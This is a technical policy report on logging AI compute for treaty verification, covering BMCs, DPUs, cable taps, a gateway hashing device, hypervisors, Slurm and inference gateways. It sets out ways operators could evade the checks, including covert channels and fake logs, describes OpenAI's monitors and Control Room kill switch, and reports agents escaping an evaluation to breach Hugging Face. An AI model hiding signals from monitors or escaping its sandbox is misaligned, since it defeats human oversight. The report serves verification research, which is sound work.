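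## The case for logging in network and management hardware

An operator with a server's administrator password can replace any program on its main processor, including the one that logs the accelerators' power readings. But the server's management controller (BMC) runs its own software, as does its network card if it is a DPU, so a modified operating system on the server does not alter their records. A verifier could also attach its own device to the cables outside the server.

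Logging devices in network and management hardware need no new accelerators and little help from accelerator makers. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) bases one of its schemes on narrow-purpose verification hardware inside data centers, together with a facility that both sides have verified and that can run computations without exposing private data. A verifier could also supply a small, single-purpose device, or both sides could inspect it.

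### A network card with its own operating system

A DPU sits between a server and the network. Nvidia's BlueField-3, for example, has 16 processor cores, 32 GB of memory and a capacity of 400 gigabits per second. It usually runs its own copy of Linux, which can also run a logging program.

Data crosses a network in packets, small blocks each with a header that gives the source and destination. From the headers alone, a DPU can record which machines exchanged data, when, and how much. In the example experiment, eight servers exchanged 690 TB in six hours. If they passed the data around in a ring, the log would contain eight lines like "server 3 to server 4, 86 TB, 09:00–15:00". The DPU could also keep a sample of the contents, such as one packet in 10,000, which would come to 69 GB for the whole experiment.

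Most of that sample would be numbers that the accelerators exchange while training the model. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* points out that such data means little on its own. Prompts, replies and files usually travel on a separate network, which connects the servers to storage and to users. In many AI data centers, the DPU serves only this network, and simpler cards carry the traffic between accelerators. That DPU would miss the 690 TB, but it could record train.py arriving and the results leaving.

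Accelerators in the same server can also exchange data over direct links, such as Nvidia's NVLink, which bypass the network cards. If the server encrypts its traffic, the DPU can log only the endpoints and volumes. Some DPUs do the encryption themselves, so a logger on the card could record the contents before encryption.

### A controller that works when the server is off

A BMC draws standby power and usually has its own network port, so an administrator can reach it even when the server has crashed or is off. It reads sensors on the circuit board and in the power supplies over low-speed connections that do not depend on the server's operating system. It also keeps an event log of restarts, overheating and failed parts.

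A baseboard management controller (BMC) can typically read an accelerator's temperature, power draw and memory errors, and on some recent systems its clock speed and utilization. These requests bypass the driver and software library, which an operator could modify to report 90 watts instead of 640. The accelerator's firmware still produces the figures, so the verifier has to trust the chip vendor.

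The power supplies provide a partial check on that vendor. Eight accelerators at 640 watts draw 5,120 watts, while eight idle ones at 90 watts draw 720. If the accelerators' firmware reported that they were idle during the experiment, the server's measured power draw would be about 4,400 watts higher than that report implied. The BMC cannot show what used the power, and its event log would contain nothing about an experiment that ran without a fault.

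### Who holds the password

Redfish, a server management standard that most large server makers support, lets a BMC's administrator create and delete accounts, change settings and install firmware. The administrator can also clear the event log. In an ordinary data center, this person works for the company that runs the servers.

DPUs follow the same pattern. Nvidia's BlueField cards have a "zero-trust" mode, which stops anyone who controls the server from changing the card. The data center's administrator instead manages the card through the card's own processor or management port. This protects a cloud company from a customer who has taken over a rented server, but it gives no protection against the cloud company itself.

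A device is technically independent if it keeps recording correctly whatever the server's software does. It is institutionally independent if someone other than the operator controls its code, keys and records. DPUs and BMCs offer a good deal of technical independence, but no institutional independence where the operator owns the machines, because the operator already has the password and doesn't need to break in.

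An agreement could transfer the password to the verifier, but few operators would accept this, because a foreign government could then use the BMCs to switch off every server in the building and the DPUs to copy or block their traffic. With a read-only account, the verifier could see the records but not stop the administrator from changing them. Security researchers have also found serious flaws in several manufacturers' BMC firmware, including some that let attackers take control of the server.

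A device made only for verification can have much less control, because it needs to copy or measure data but doesn't need to restart anything.

### Taps on the cables

A network tap copies the data on a link without otherwise taking part in the communication. Stock exchanges, telephone companies and defense networks already use taps. According to *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the German stock exchange Deutsche Börse used 60 devices to copy, timestamp and store its network traffic in Frankfurt, where financial regulation requires such evidence.

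Baker and colleagues propose using taps to log a random sample of the data passing between racks, servers or individual AI accelerators, including the small programs the accelerators run. The verifier would compare the sample with the operator's account of the work. As with other add-on devices, both sides would vet the design and limit what the taps could transmit.

The closer a tap is to the chip, the more it can record and the harder it is to build. Links between servers carry around 100 GB per second, follow relatively open specifications, and use parts that engineers can replace. Links between accelerators, or between an accelerator and its memory, carry terabytes per second. Tapping these would mean redesigning some of the most advanced parts of the machine. NVLink, which connects Nvidia's accelerators, is proprietary, and manufacturers put the memory in the same package as the chip.

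Even the slower links produce too much data to store. At 100 GB per second, a tap would fill a 1 TB drive every ten seconds, so it would have to sample the traffic or process it immediately. Encryption is another obstacle. The operator could disclose its keys to trusted analysis chips or turn off the accelerators' confidential computing mode, but this might weaken its security.

The analysis also has a large gap. The verifier would need to establish from the sampled traffic that the cluster ran only the declared code, which Baker and colleagues call an unsolved problem. The verifier could predict the traffic from that code and look for differences, or try to reconstruct the code from the traffic.

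An operator could also keep most of an experiment's traffic away from server-level taps by running it inside one server. The example needs 384 accelerator-hours, which eight accelerators in one server can supply in 48 hours. The heavy traffic between them would stay on NVLink, so the taps would record little beyond the code and data going in and the results coming out. The operator might not even need to slow the experiment down, because Nvidia's NVL72 system directly links 72 accelerators, more than the 64 in the original run.

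Baker and colleagues think external devices suit agreements that can tolerate a relatively small undeclared share of computing. Such a share may be acceptable for limits on very large training runs, but the example experiment uses only 0.16% of a day's capacity in a facility with 10,000 accelerators.

### A checkpoint at the edge of the cluster

A verifier could monitor the boundary of the whole cluster instead of tapping every server. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a Secure Gateway Device that would hash everything entering or leaving the cluster. As in the tap system described earlier, the verifier would receive only the hashes, and could later demand the data behind a random sample of them for re-running in a secure facility.

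The sample can be small. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

The preferred position for the device is just inside the point where the data center decrypts internet traffic, so that it hashes readable prompts and replies. If the operator also encrypts its internal traffic, the device hashes the encrypted version, and the operator has to store the keys for later checks.

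Hashing alone would leave room for hidden messages. When a computer opens a connection, it chooses a port number, which identifies its end of the exchange. A data center typically has about 28,000 numbers to choose from, so a choice that looks random could carry almost 15 bits of secret information. An operator could also hide a message in the timing of packets. The device therefore has to clean the traffic as well as record it:

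| Part | Job | How the two sides check it |
|---|---|---|
| Active warden | Overwrites header fields that could carry messages, and releases packets on a fixed schedule | Both sides compare its output with the agreed values |
| Two number generators, one from each side | Supply the random values for the warden | Each commits to a number before either reveals one, and the device combines the two |
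| Hash processor | Hashes the contents of each group of packets and sends the hash to the verifier | The operator receives a copy and recomputes the hash |
| Re-timer, run by the operator | Retransmits the hashes to remove any signal hidden in their timing or light | The verifier's hash processor receives a copy and compares it with what it sent |
| Passive optical splitters | Divide the light in one fiber between two, so both sides receive the same data | Both sides inspect them |

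The splitters are important because they let each side avoid relying on the other's chips. Baker and colleagues hope that joint vetting can make a device acceptable to both sides, but *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* treats every chip as untrusted unless the side relying on it made it domestically. Researchers have shown that an attacker can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding a component or altering the layout. By contrast, the simplest splitter is two or more glass fibers fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

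The operator also needs to know that the hashes do not reveal its data. Nobody can reverse a hash, but the verifier could hash likely inputs and look for matches. Language models typically choose each token from around 200,000 options. If each hash covered a single token in a predictable format, the verifier could work out every reply with a table of 200,000 hashes. Cankaya and colleagues suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time, or covering many packets with each hash.

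Storage appears affordable. Under deliberately wasteful assumptions, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would send out about 1,260 petabytes of data a year. Hard drives to store it would cost around €22.5 million, under 1% of the cost of a data center of that size by the paper's estimate.

### What exists so far

The Secure Gateway Device is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues report a software simulation that ran at about 39 megabits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. The researchers expect a small hardware demonstration to take a few engineers several months.

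Confidence in this approach comes mainly from existing parts. Companies sell network taps that work at 10 to 400 gigabits per second, and researchers have built an active warden from a programmable switch that handles 100 gigabits per second. Nobody has combined these parts into a device that withstands attacks by both parties using it. Nobody has yet built an active warden into fixed circuits either, which would be harder to attack than a programmable switch.

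A related proposal, *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, is at a similar stage and sketches a plan for a prototype. Its "verifier interlock" would record commitments to encrypted traffic. The operator would then have to show that a permitted computation predicts randomly chosen outputs. Closer predictions leave less room in the outputs for results from undeclared work.

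### Results small enough to smuggle out

The Secure Gateway Device tries to stop the results of a secret experiment from leaving, but it does not stop the experiment from running. This approach assumes that practically all useful results are too large to send through the few hidden channels that remain. That is plausible for a trained model, whose files can occupy a terabyte, but much less convincing for research.

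Researchers could write fifty candidate training methods outside the data center and test them inside. They could hide the code in the text of incoming requests, because the device does not limit hidden messages there. To report which method worked best, the cluster would only have to send out a number between 1 and 50, which takes six bits. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a faked hardware failure could convey up to 13 bits by where it cuts off a reply. The fake could be hidden among the genuine failures, of which a cluster of 200,000 accelerators would have about 96 a day.

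The replies themselves remain a much larger channel for hidden data. Small differences in how accelerators do arithmetic can change a model's choice of words, so the verifier has to accept some variation when it re-runs a request. An operator could use that variation to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. If all 200,000 accelerators were serving users at full speed, this would add up to 40 megabits per second, enough to send a terabyte in under three days. More exactly repeatable computation could shrink this channel, but reducing it from 40 megabits per second to fewer than six bits in total would take more than an incremental improvement.

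Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge the danger of hidden work whose results can leave the cluster in a tiny signal, and recommend separate checks on how the cluster uses its computing power. Restrictions on AI research would have to rely mostly on those checks, because the results may not need to leave if the operator can use the winning method on the same cluster.

### The three tests outside the server

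The BMC has the best coverage, because no job can run without power. DPUs and server-level taps record only work that uses their part of the network. The Secure Gateway Device covers a cluster only if data has no other way out. That would require guards or cameras to monitor who enters and what they touch, and sensors to check for radio or sound signals from the servers.

The boundary's position also determines how much the records reveal about research. If it surrounds the whole building, an agent's 2,000 calls to a model in the same building never cross it. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* suggests boundaries around groups of a few hundred accelerators for systems that serve models. If the agent's software runs outside the group that serves the model, its calls would cross the boundary, and the verifier could challenge any of them. The operator could supply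 an index that matches each range of hashes to a prompt, reply or file. The secure facility could check whether the index is accurate by comparing it with the original data.

This would let network hardware log some of the semantic information available at higher layers. It would also require far more devices than logging at a single boundary, and the verifier would have to find the research among the rest of the traffic.

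Tamper resistance depends on who controls the device. An ordinary DPU or BMC does not resist tampering by its owner. The Secure Gateway Device would do better, because the verifier already has the hashes and the operator cannot change them later. But the device is still in the operator's building, and nobody has settled how to install and power it securely, or how to protect the alarm that sounds when the two sides' processors disagree. Some of these alarms will be false, because a cosmic ray can flip a bit.

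DPUs and most BMCs are hard to inspect completely because they run general-purpose operating systems. A tap could be much smaller if its circuits only read headers and computed hashes. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that twelve hashing circuits could process about 410 gigabits per second and would occupy 13% of a field-programmable gate array costing around $4,000 or less. Engineers configure this type of chip after it is manufactured, which makes it harder to sabotage in advance because the attacker does not know what circuit it will contain. The complicated software for interpreting the data would run in the secure facility.

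Traffic keeps flowing if a passive tap fails, but the Secure Gateway Device sits in the path of the traffic and could block it if the device failed. The cluster's users would then be cut off until someone repaired it. An experiment already running on the 64 accelerators would continue even if the device blocked traffic.

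## The case for logging in the hypervisor and the job scheduler

A power meter or a network tap can show that eight servers were busy from 09:00 to 15:00, but not who was using them. In the example experiment, the hypervisor's record connects those servers to account R7, and the scheduler's record connects them to the user agent-3 and the script train.py. The hypervisor and the scheduler are the lowest layers at which a record normally names an account or a job.

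Companies already keep such records to bill customers, investigate break-ins and decide when to buy more machines. A verifier could start using the records without waiting for new chips or new devices on the cables.

### What cloud companies already collect

For *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues read cloud companies' privacy policies and interviewed six providers between October 2023 and February 2024 to learn how much the companies know about their customers' work. The table summarizes their findings.

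| Type of data | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer evade it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, payment card, times of access | Yes | Often, by giving false details |
| Billing records | Machines requested, hours of use | Yes | Very difficult or impossible |
| Cluster readings | Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes | Yes, but the work probably runs less efficiently |
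| Server readings | How busy the accelerators and their memory are | Some do | Yes, but the work probably runs less efficiently |
| The work itself | Code, data, training settings | No, by design | Does not arise |

The billing records are the most useful to a verifier because a customer cannot occupy 64 accelerators for six hours while the provider's system records only eight. But the last column holds only if the provider is honest. A company that runs research on its own machines can put anything it likes in its internal accounts. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that a developer with its own data centers has an incentive to collude with itself, and they suggest whistleblower schemes or direct inspections in response. Where the owner and the developer are separate firms, the owner might serve as an independent witness.

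Ansari rates provider metadata and billing records "currently deployable", the highest of his four grades. He considers incompleteness their main weakness, because each provider's records cover only its own customers. The records leave out machines on a company's own premises, and nobody combines records from different providers. A developer could therefore split its experiments among three cloud companies, none of which would know the total.

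A 2023 US executive order sought to use such records by making cloud companies report foreign customers who trained the largest models. The government revoked the order in January 2025, and Ansari notes that no one has tested how accurate this kind of reporting is when someone tries to deceive the provider.

Heim and colleagues also designed their scheme for much larger jobs than the example experiment. The executive order's threshold was 10^26 operations, which they estimate would occupy about 60,000 H100s for 90 days. Few customers can rent that many, so a provider could ignore the vast majority of jobs. These would include most of what the paper calls the design stage, when researchers try out different models, algorithms and datasets. An agreement restricting AI research is aimed at that stage. Billing records exist for small jobs too, so a verifier could drop the size filter, but it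 would then have a great many records to examine and little in them to distinguish research from other work.

### Logging beneath the operating system

Anyone who takes over a server's operating system can falsify the logs it writes. A hypervisor runs beneath the operating system of each virtual machine, so software inside the virtual machine normally cannot access the hypervisor's log.

In 2002, researchers at the University of Michigan built ReVirt, a system that ran an entire operating system inside a virtual machine and did the logging underneath. Logging continued even if an intruder replaced the operating system's core, and the log was detailed enough to re-run everything the virtual machine had done, instruction by instruction.

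ReVirt did not have to store every instruction to do this. A computer that starts from the same state and receives the same inputs at the same moments will repeat its work exactly. ReVirt therefore saved a copy of the virtual machine's disk, then recorded only what a re-run could not work out for itself:

- data that arrived from outside, such as keystrokes and network packets;
- the exact instruction at which each interruption occurred.

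If a key press interrupted a program during the third pass through a loop, for example, the re-run had to interrupt it at the same point in that pass. Logging slowed the tested programs by at most 8%. Running them in a virtual machine caused a larger slowdown, 13% to 58% for programs that relied heavily on the operating system. One disk could hold several months of logs.

A log like this would be close to ideal for a verifier, who could replay the virtual machine and watch the agent write train.py, start the job and read the results. But ReVirt did not handle machines in which several processors share memory, because the order in which they access it affects the outcome, so the log would have to record that order. An AI server has dozens of processor cores. It also has accelerators, and ReVirt's method would have to treat everything they send to the virtual machine as data from outside.

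ReVirt was also designed to protect the log from a different adversary, an intruder inside the virtual machine. Its design assumes the underlying machine can be trusted, but in an AI data center that machine belongs to the owner.

Commercial hypervisors usually log much less than ReVirt did. They can record when a virtual machine started and stopped, which disk image it started from, which devices it received, and how much data it exchanged with storage and the network. A hypervisor can also examine a running virtual machine's memory, a technique called virtual machine introspection, but somebody then has to interpret the contents.

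### Accelerators that bypass the hypervisor

A hypervisor can share a device among virtual machines by emulating it. Each virtual machine sends requests to an emulated disk or network card, and the hypervisor carries them out on the real one. This lets the hypervisor record every request, but handling each one takes time, and the delays add up in AI work because it sends accelerators a rapid stream of commands.

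Cloud companies therefore often use pass-through, which assigns a whole accelerator directly to one virtual machine. In *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain that only the driver inside that virtual machine can then access the accelerator. Commands go straight from the driver to the accelerator. In the example, the hypervisor records that it attached eight accelerators to virtual machine 201 at 08:58 and took them back at 15:03, but it has no record of the commands sent in between.

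The machine's owner cannot easily fill this gap by running its own driver. In a guide to operating these systems, NVIDIA (2025) says that the host (the system that runs the hypervisor) typically loads a stub driver, a placeholder that hides the accelerator from the host's other software. If the owner installs the real driver on the host and that driver takes control of the accelerator, the virtual machine can no longer use the accelerator. The driver's utilization and power readings are therefore available to the customer's software but not to the owner's.

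Bare-metal servers have no hypervisor. The cloud provider gives the customer the entire machine, and the customer chooses all the software, including the operating system. This suits a developer that rents whole servers and does not share them. Heim and colleagues note that the provider still controls the network but consider accelerator utilization difficult to collect on such machines. The provider still knows which servers it assigned to each customer and for how long.

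An agreement could require a hypervisor under every server, including those an AI company owns. With pass-through, this might not slow the accelerators much. But the hypervisors would record which virtual machines had which accelerators, so a company that gives one research team the same 64 accelerators all year would generate only a handful of entries.

### Encryption against the machine's owner

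Confidential computing encrypts a customer's work so that the machine's owner cannot read it. Hospitals and banks want this for their records, and AI developers want it for their models. But it also hides much of what a hypervisor could otherwise log for a verifier.

The server's main processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor cannot obtain. The accelerator cannot read that memory directly either. The driver in the virtual machine therefore encrypts data for the accelerator with a key that the two share, then places it in a "bounce buffer", an area of ordinary memory that both can reach. The accelerator copies the data from the buffer and decrypts it internally. The hypervisor can read the buffer, but it contains only encrypted data.

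The hypervisor can still record when the virtual machine ran, which accelerators it had and how much data crossed the network. Introspection no longer works, because the hypervisor can't read the virtual machine's memory.

In full confidential computing mode, Nertney and Mandakolathur write, Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips disable their performance counters because someone could use them as a side channel to infer what the chip is doing. A verifier would want to use the counters for the same purpose. Ansari's cheapest design for a compute meter would adapt these counters, so it would need changes to work in this mode. The chips also let a server's management controller read only basic information about the card's health, which weakens one of the main ways to monitor an accelerator without relying on the server's software.

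Nvidia offers a mode called CC-DevTools, in which the counters work and most of the encryption stays on. Nvidia's *Confidential Computing definitions* still list it as a separate setting. An accelerator's attestation report shows when the mode is active, so a verifier could require the mode and check that it is on. However, the mode is meant for developers who want to speed up their own programs. The counter readings would go to software the developer controls, and the developer would lose some protection from the machine's owner.

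Turning off confidential computing would let the owner see more again. According to NVIDIA, the hypervisor's host issues the commands that turn it on or off for the H100, so the owner could comply with an agreement that banned confidential computing. The developer would then have to trust the owner with its models. The developer could also learn from the attestation that the protection was off and take its work elsewhere.

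Performance is unlikely to discourage companies from using the protection. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports throughput losses of 1.0% to 7.5% for one large language model across 14 combinations of load and text length. NVIDIA ran this test itself, and it covers inference on up to eight accelerators, not training. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, describes the switch to confidential computing as seamless for users.

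Ansari describes confidential computing on accelerators as limited to one chip at a time, but by August 2025 Nertney and Mandakolathur described virtual machines with eight Blackwell accelerators and encrypted links between them. The example experiment would be harder to run this way because it uses eight such servers. NVIDIA's 2025 guide lists direct access to accelerator memory by network cards as unsupported, so traffic between servers would have to take a slower route. A developer that wanted to hide the experiment from the owner could avoid this problem by running it on a single server for 48 hours.

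Confidential computing could also help a verifier. If the developer's virtual machine included an approved logging program, attestation could show that the program had loaded, and the encryption would stop the machine's owner from altering it. The program would have access to far more than the hypervisor does. But Nvidia's protections do not cover sophisticated physical attacks, which a state could carry out in its own data center. The owner can also stop the program from sending logs by disconnecting the network or cutting the power.

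### What a job record contains

Slurm is a widely used scheduler for large computing clusters. It can store a line for each job in a database, and the example experiment's line might include these fields:

| Slurm field | Value | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| JobID | 88213 | Slurm |
| User | agent-3 | The login account that submitted the job |
| Account | optim-b | Chosen from the projects the user may charge |
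| JobName | train.py | Free text, or the script's file name if the user gives none |
| NodeList | server[1-8] | Slurm |
| AllocTRES | gres/gpu=64 | Slurm |
| Start, End | 09:00, 15:00 | Slurm |
| State | COMPLETED | Slurm, from how the job ended |
| ExitCode | 0:0 | The program, as it finishes |

Slurm records which machines a job used and when it ran, but most of the information about what the job was for comes from whoever submitted it. The agent could call the job "xray-7", and Slurm would accept the name without checking it against the code. The last two fields don't show whether the experiment worked. COMPLETED means only that the program ran to the end without reporting an error, so it would appear even if the new training method had been useless.

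Slurm can also save the script that starts each job. The script is more informative than a name, but it is often just a few lines that run code stored elsewhere. If it reads "run train.py with settings file B", an inspector still needs both files as they were at 09:00. The operator could keep a copy of each with the job record. The record would then give a fairly detailed description of the experiment, but not the agent's reasons for trying it.

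Kubernetes, another common scheduler, runs software in containers, which package a program with the files it needs. Its records include the container's name, the image it started from, the server it ran on and the exit code. But by default Kubernetes deletes its event records after an hour, and administrators have to configure the more permanent audit log themselves.

Most of these fields remain available under confidential computing, because the scheduler still has to track which accelerators are free. NVIDIA's *GPU Operator with Confidential Containers and Kata* describes a component that reports pass-through accelerators to Kubernetes so that Kubernetes can assign them.

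The more serious difficulty is that one job can contain many experiments. If the agent reserves the 64 accelerators for 30 days and runs its own queue of work inside the reservation, it could complete 120 six-hour experiments in a row, and the main job record would be a single line showing 46,080 accelerator-hours. Slurm adds a line for each step that a user starts with Slurm's own launch command, but programs can start other programs without using that command. Heim and colleagues make a similar point about rented machines, which a customer could use for one training run, several small ones or serving a model. From the total, a verifier can work out the largest single run that could have taken place, but not how many runs there were.

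An agreement could make the records more detailed by limiting reservations to a few hours. This would be awkward for legitimate training runs that last for months, and an agent could still fit dozens of very small experiments into each reservation.

### A hypervisor as the logging point

In a cluster where every server runs a hypervisor, no customer can start a virtual machine or receive an accelerator without it. Hypervisor logs therefore cover customers well, but not the owner, who can restart a server from a different disk and use it without a hypervisor. The log would be empty for those hours, as if the server were switched off or under repair. The verifier would need a full inventory of servers and some independent sign of activity, such as power readings, to detect this use.

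Tampering with the log is also harder for a customer than for the owner. A customer would have to break out of its virtual machine, which is difficult, while the owner's administrators can replace the hypervisor. Attestation could reveal the replacement, although an attacker who took over a hypervisor after it started might not change the measurements that attestation checks.

Hypervisors can be smaller than operating systems because they can offer virtual machines far fewer functions than an operating system offers its programs. ReVirt's virtual machine could use less than 7% of the requests available to ordinary programs on the host. However, KVM, a hypervisor common in cloud computing, is part of Linux, so its trusted computing base includes much of the Linux kernel. A hypervisor built only to assign whole devices and log the assignments could be much smaller, partly because with pass-through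 it would not have to imitate an accelerator.

The hypervisor could also fail closed by refusing to start a virtual machine until the verifier had acknowledged the log entry. That would control only the start of the work, because a virtual machine that ran for a year would need just one acknowledgement.

### A scheduler as the logging point

Schedulers have worse coverage because an administrator can bypass them by logging in to a server directly. Slurm has an optional module that blocks direct logins by users with no job on that server, but the operator installs it and can exempt anyone.

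The records are also easy to alter. Slurm keeps them in an ordinary database, where an administrator with the password can change "optim-b" to "xray-7" or delete the entry. The verifier would notice only if it already had a hash of the entry.

A complete inspection would have to cover hundreds of thousands of lines of code for Slurm or millions for Kubernetes, plus the operating systems they run on. By Anderson's standard, both schedulers are too big to analyse fully. A verifier could instead ask for a small program that approves each job before it starts, but that program would still rely on the scheduler to send it every job.

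Slurm can already run such a program as a prolog, a short script that runs on each server before a job begins. If the script fails, Slurm normally takes the server out of service and returns the job to the queue. If the prolog waited for the verifier's receipt, no job could start without one unless an administrator removed the prolog.

If the accounting database is unreachable, Slurm keeps starting jobs and queues their accounting records. When the queue is full, Slurm discards records by default. An administrator can set the scheduler's controller to shut down instead, which protects the records but stops new jobs from starting until someone fixes the fault.

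## The case for logging at the inference gateway

An AI agent needs a model's replies to plan, write code and interpret results, so every step of automated research produces a request for model output. In the example experiment, the inference gateway handled 2,000 requests, from the agent's first idea at 08:10 to its verdict at 15:40, while the scheduler recorded one job.

The gateway is also the lowest layer that normally handles the research as readable text. It suits an agreement aimed specifically at automated research, because people who design and run experiments by hand send few requests through it.

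### What a request record can hold

A record of one request from the example might look like this:

| Field | Invented value | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 08:41:07 | Gateway |
| Model version | research-model-7 | Gateway |
| Job identifier | J-5521 | Attached by the agent's software |
| Tokens in and out | 19,240 and 910 | Gateway |
| Prompt | The task, the conversation so far and the output of the last test | Agent's software |
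| Output | "Rule B should need fewer steps. Compare it with the old rule." | Model |
| Tool request | Create the file train.py | Model |

The tool request is in the record because a model can only produce text. To create a file or start a job, it writes a request in an agreed format, and the agent's software carries it out. The software then puts the result into the next prompt so the model can respond to it.

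The gateway can therefore record both what the agent tried to do and what it learned. One output would contain the code of train.py, and a later one would contain the command to run it on 64 accelerators. Soon after 15:00, a prompt would contain the errors of 2.31 and 2.38, and the output that followed would recommend rule B. However, the gateway does not carry out the actions itself, so it relies on the software to report the results accurately.

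### Metadata or full content

The first four fields are metadata, which describes a request without including its text, and the last three are content. At roughly 200 bytes a line, the metadata for all 2,000 requests would take up about 400 kilobytes. The text would take up about 160 megabytes, which is 400 times as much but still less than many phone videos, so storage space is unlikely to determine which kind of log to keep.

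Metadata would be enough to enforce some rules. If an agreement limited the amount of research that agents could do, or which models could do it, a verifier could check token counts and model versions without reading any prompts.

OpenAI has published internal measurements that illustrate what a verifier could learn from such counts. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, the company's median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on model output by mid-August, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was spending over $7,000. Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work; before June, they had worked less than the humans. A verifier could calculate the spending from token counts and a price list, and estimate the agents' hours from the times of their requests.

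Companies already count tokens carefully when customers are paying. ZenML's *Real-Time Access Control and Credit System for High-Scale LLM Products* describes a system OpenAI built for its coding agent, Codex, and its video generator, Sora. The system deducts credits as people use these products and keeps an audit trail. Customers can complain if they are overcharged, but internal research has no outside customer to catch mistakes, because the same company makes the requests and counts them.

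A verifier can tell little from metadata about the subject of the work. An agent repairing the company's website could send 2,000 requests of the same sizes to the same model. If the agreement restricts research by topic, as the 2025 draft treaty does, the verifier needs the text.

The text passing through the gateway is also harder to disguise than a job name. An operator can name any job "xray-7" without affecting how it runs, but an agent improving a training method has to describe that method in terms the model can use. The operator could invent code words, but it would have to explain them in the prompt or train the model to understand them, and using them might make the research worse.

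An operator could still let the real conversation pass and store a fake one. Sampled recomputation, a technique listed in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026), would increase the computing needed to do this. A verifier re-runs some of the recorded requests, so a fake reply would have to be one that the declared model could plausibly give to the fake prompt. The operator would probably have to run the model to get such replies, which would take about as much computing as a real conversation of the same length.

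### Reading the text

At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 95 hours to read everything the model wrote during the example experiment. Models would have to do most of the reading, as they already do at OpenAI.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system with several stages. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, small classifiers first look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. A second model then reads the agent's recent conversations, reasoning and tool use. If it flags something, an investigating agent reads the available transcripts and reconstructs the sequence of events. Internal Codex traffic and reinforcement learning runs for the most advanced models skip the first stage and go straight to the second. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens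 whatever led to good results.)

Monitoring takes a lot of computing power. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* quotes the company's estimate of "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored", or about one accelerator doing the monitoring for every five being monitored. OpenAI did not disclose how much of its total computing it monitors.

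The monitors look for deception, unauthorized actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. A treaty verifier would instead want to know whether an agent was doing restricted research. Most agents inside an AI company's research division are probably doing some kind of AI research, so a classifier that only detected AI research would flag nearly everything. A useful classifier would have to distinguish, say, a banned way of cutting training costs from a permitted way of adapting a model to read X-rays, even though the two might share much of their code.

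Stored text lets investigators look for things they didn't know about at the time. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its new monitors, which it could not have done with only token counts. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in the replay, the monitors raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face.

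The main objection to a full-content log is that it would contain the company's most valuable ideas. As in the schemes for network taps, the company could send the verifier only the metadata and hashes of the text, and answer random checks in a secure facility.

### How Control Room works

OpenAI's *Control Room*, announced on 9 November 2026 and already in use, shows how a company can make model output depend on a central record. The system tracks research jobs that use models and can stop them from getting any more output.

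Logging at the inference gateway covers reinforcement learning, evaluations and data processing, among other work. The check takes place in the inference engine, the software that runs a model on accelerators and generates its replies. There are many engines, so the gateway is the same check repeated in each engine rather than a single point that all requests pass through.

ETV Bharat's *Explained* (2026) sets out the sequence:

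1. A researcher starts a job. The job's code registers with Control Room, asks for an identifier and links the job to an approved safety case.
2. Control Room records the job and returns the identifier.
3. The job's code attaches the identifier to each request it sends to an inference engine.
4. Before answering, the engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission to run.
5. If it does, the engine generates the reply. If a person or a monitoring system has stopped the job, the engine refuses.

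A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI requires one for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. For a verifier, a link from each request to its safety case would be at least as useful as the ability to stop a job, because it would show a purpose that somebody approved before the work began. A Slurm job name does not show this. An agreement could add a category, such as "controlled research", to the registration and require that the verifier receive a copy.

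The identifier also groups requests that would otherwise look unrelated. A job may use several models on different engines, and all its requests should have the same identifier.

If Control Room fails or an attacker disables it, the engines refuse every request until it works again. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this already applied to research on the most advanced models at the time of the announcement, and that OpenAI would extend it to other research within days.

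Stopping a job takes up to 35 seconds after Control Room receives the instruction. OpenAI attributes the delay to a caching layer that handles the large volume of permission checks, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*. The cache reuses recent answers, so an engine can briefly keep accepting a job after someone has stopped it. The agent in the example made a request every 13.5 seconds on average, so it could get two or three more replies. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

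The cache also affects where to put a log, because an engine that can reuse an earlier permission may not query the central service for every request. A complete record would therefore have to come from the engines, with the central service supplying the details of each job.

### Why OpenAI put the check beside the model

Raj reports that OpenAI decided against putting the stop mechanism in the research code, where programmers know most about each experiment, because research jobs are decentralized and change frequently. Each team runs its own code, so every team would need to include a safety feature there and keep it working.

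The inference layer has fewer routes through the software, and those routes are more centralized and uniform. One change to a common engine can cover hundreds of experiments whose authors have never read the engine's code. A stop at this layer also works when a job misbehaves. The job's code keeps running and may keep sending requests, but it gets no more replies.

The gateway is a more practical place to log than the software that runs the agents, because a verifier would rather inspect a handful of inference engines than every research team's changing code. The agent software can still keep a tidier record of each experiment.

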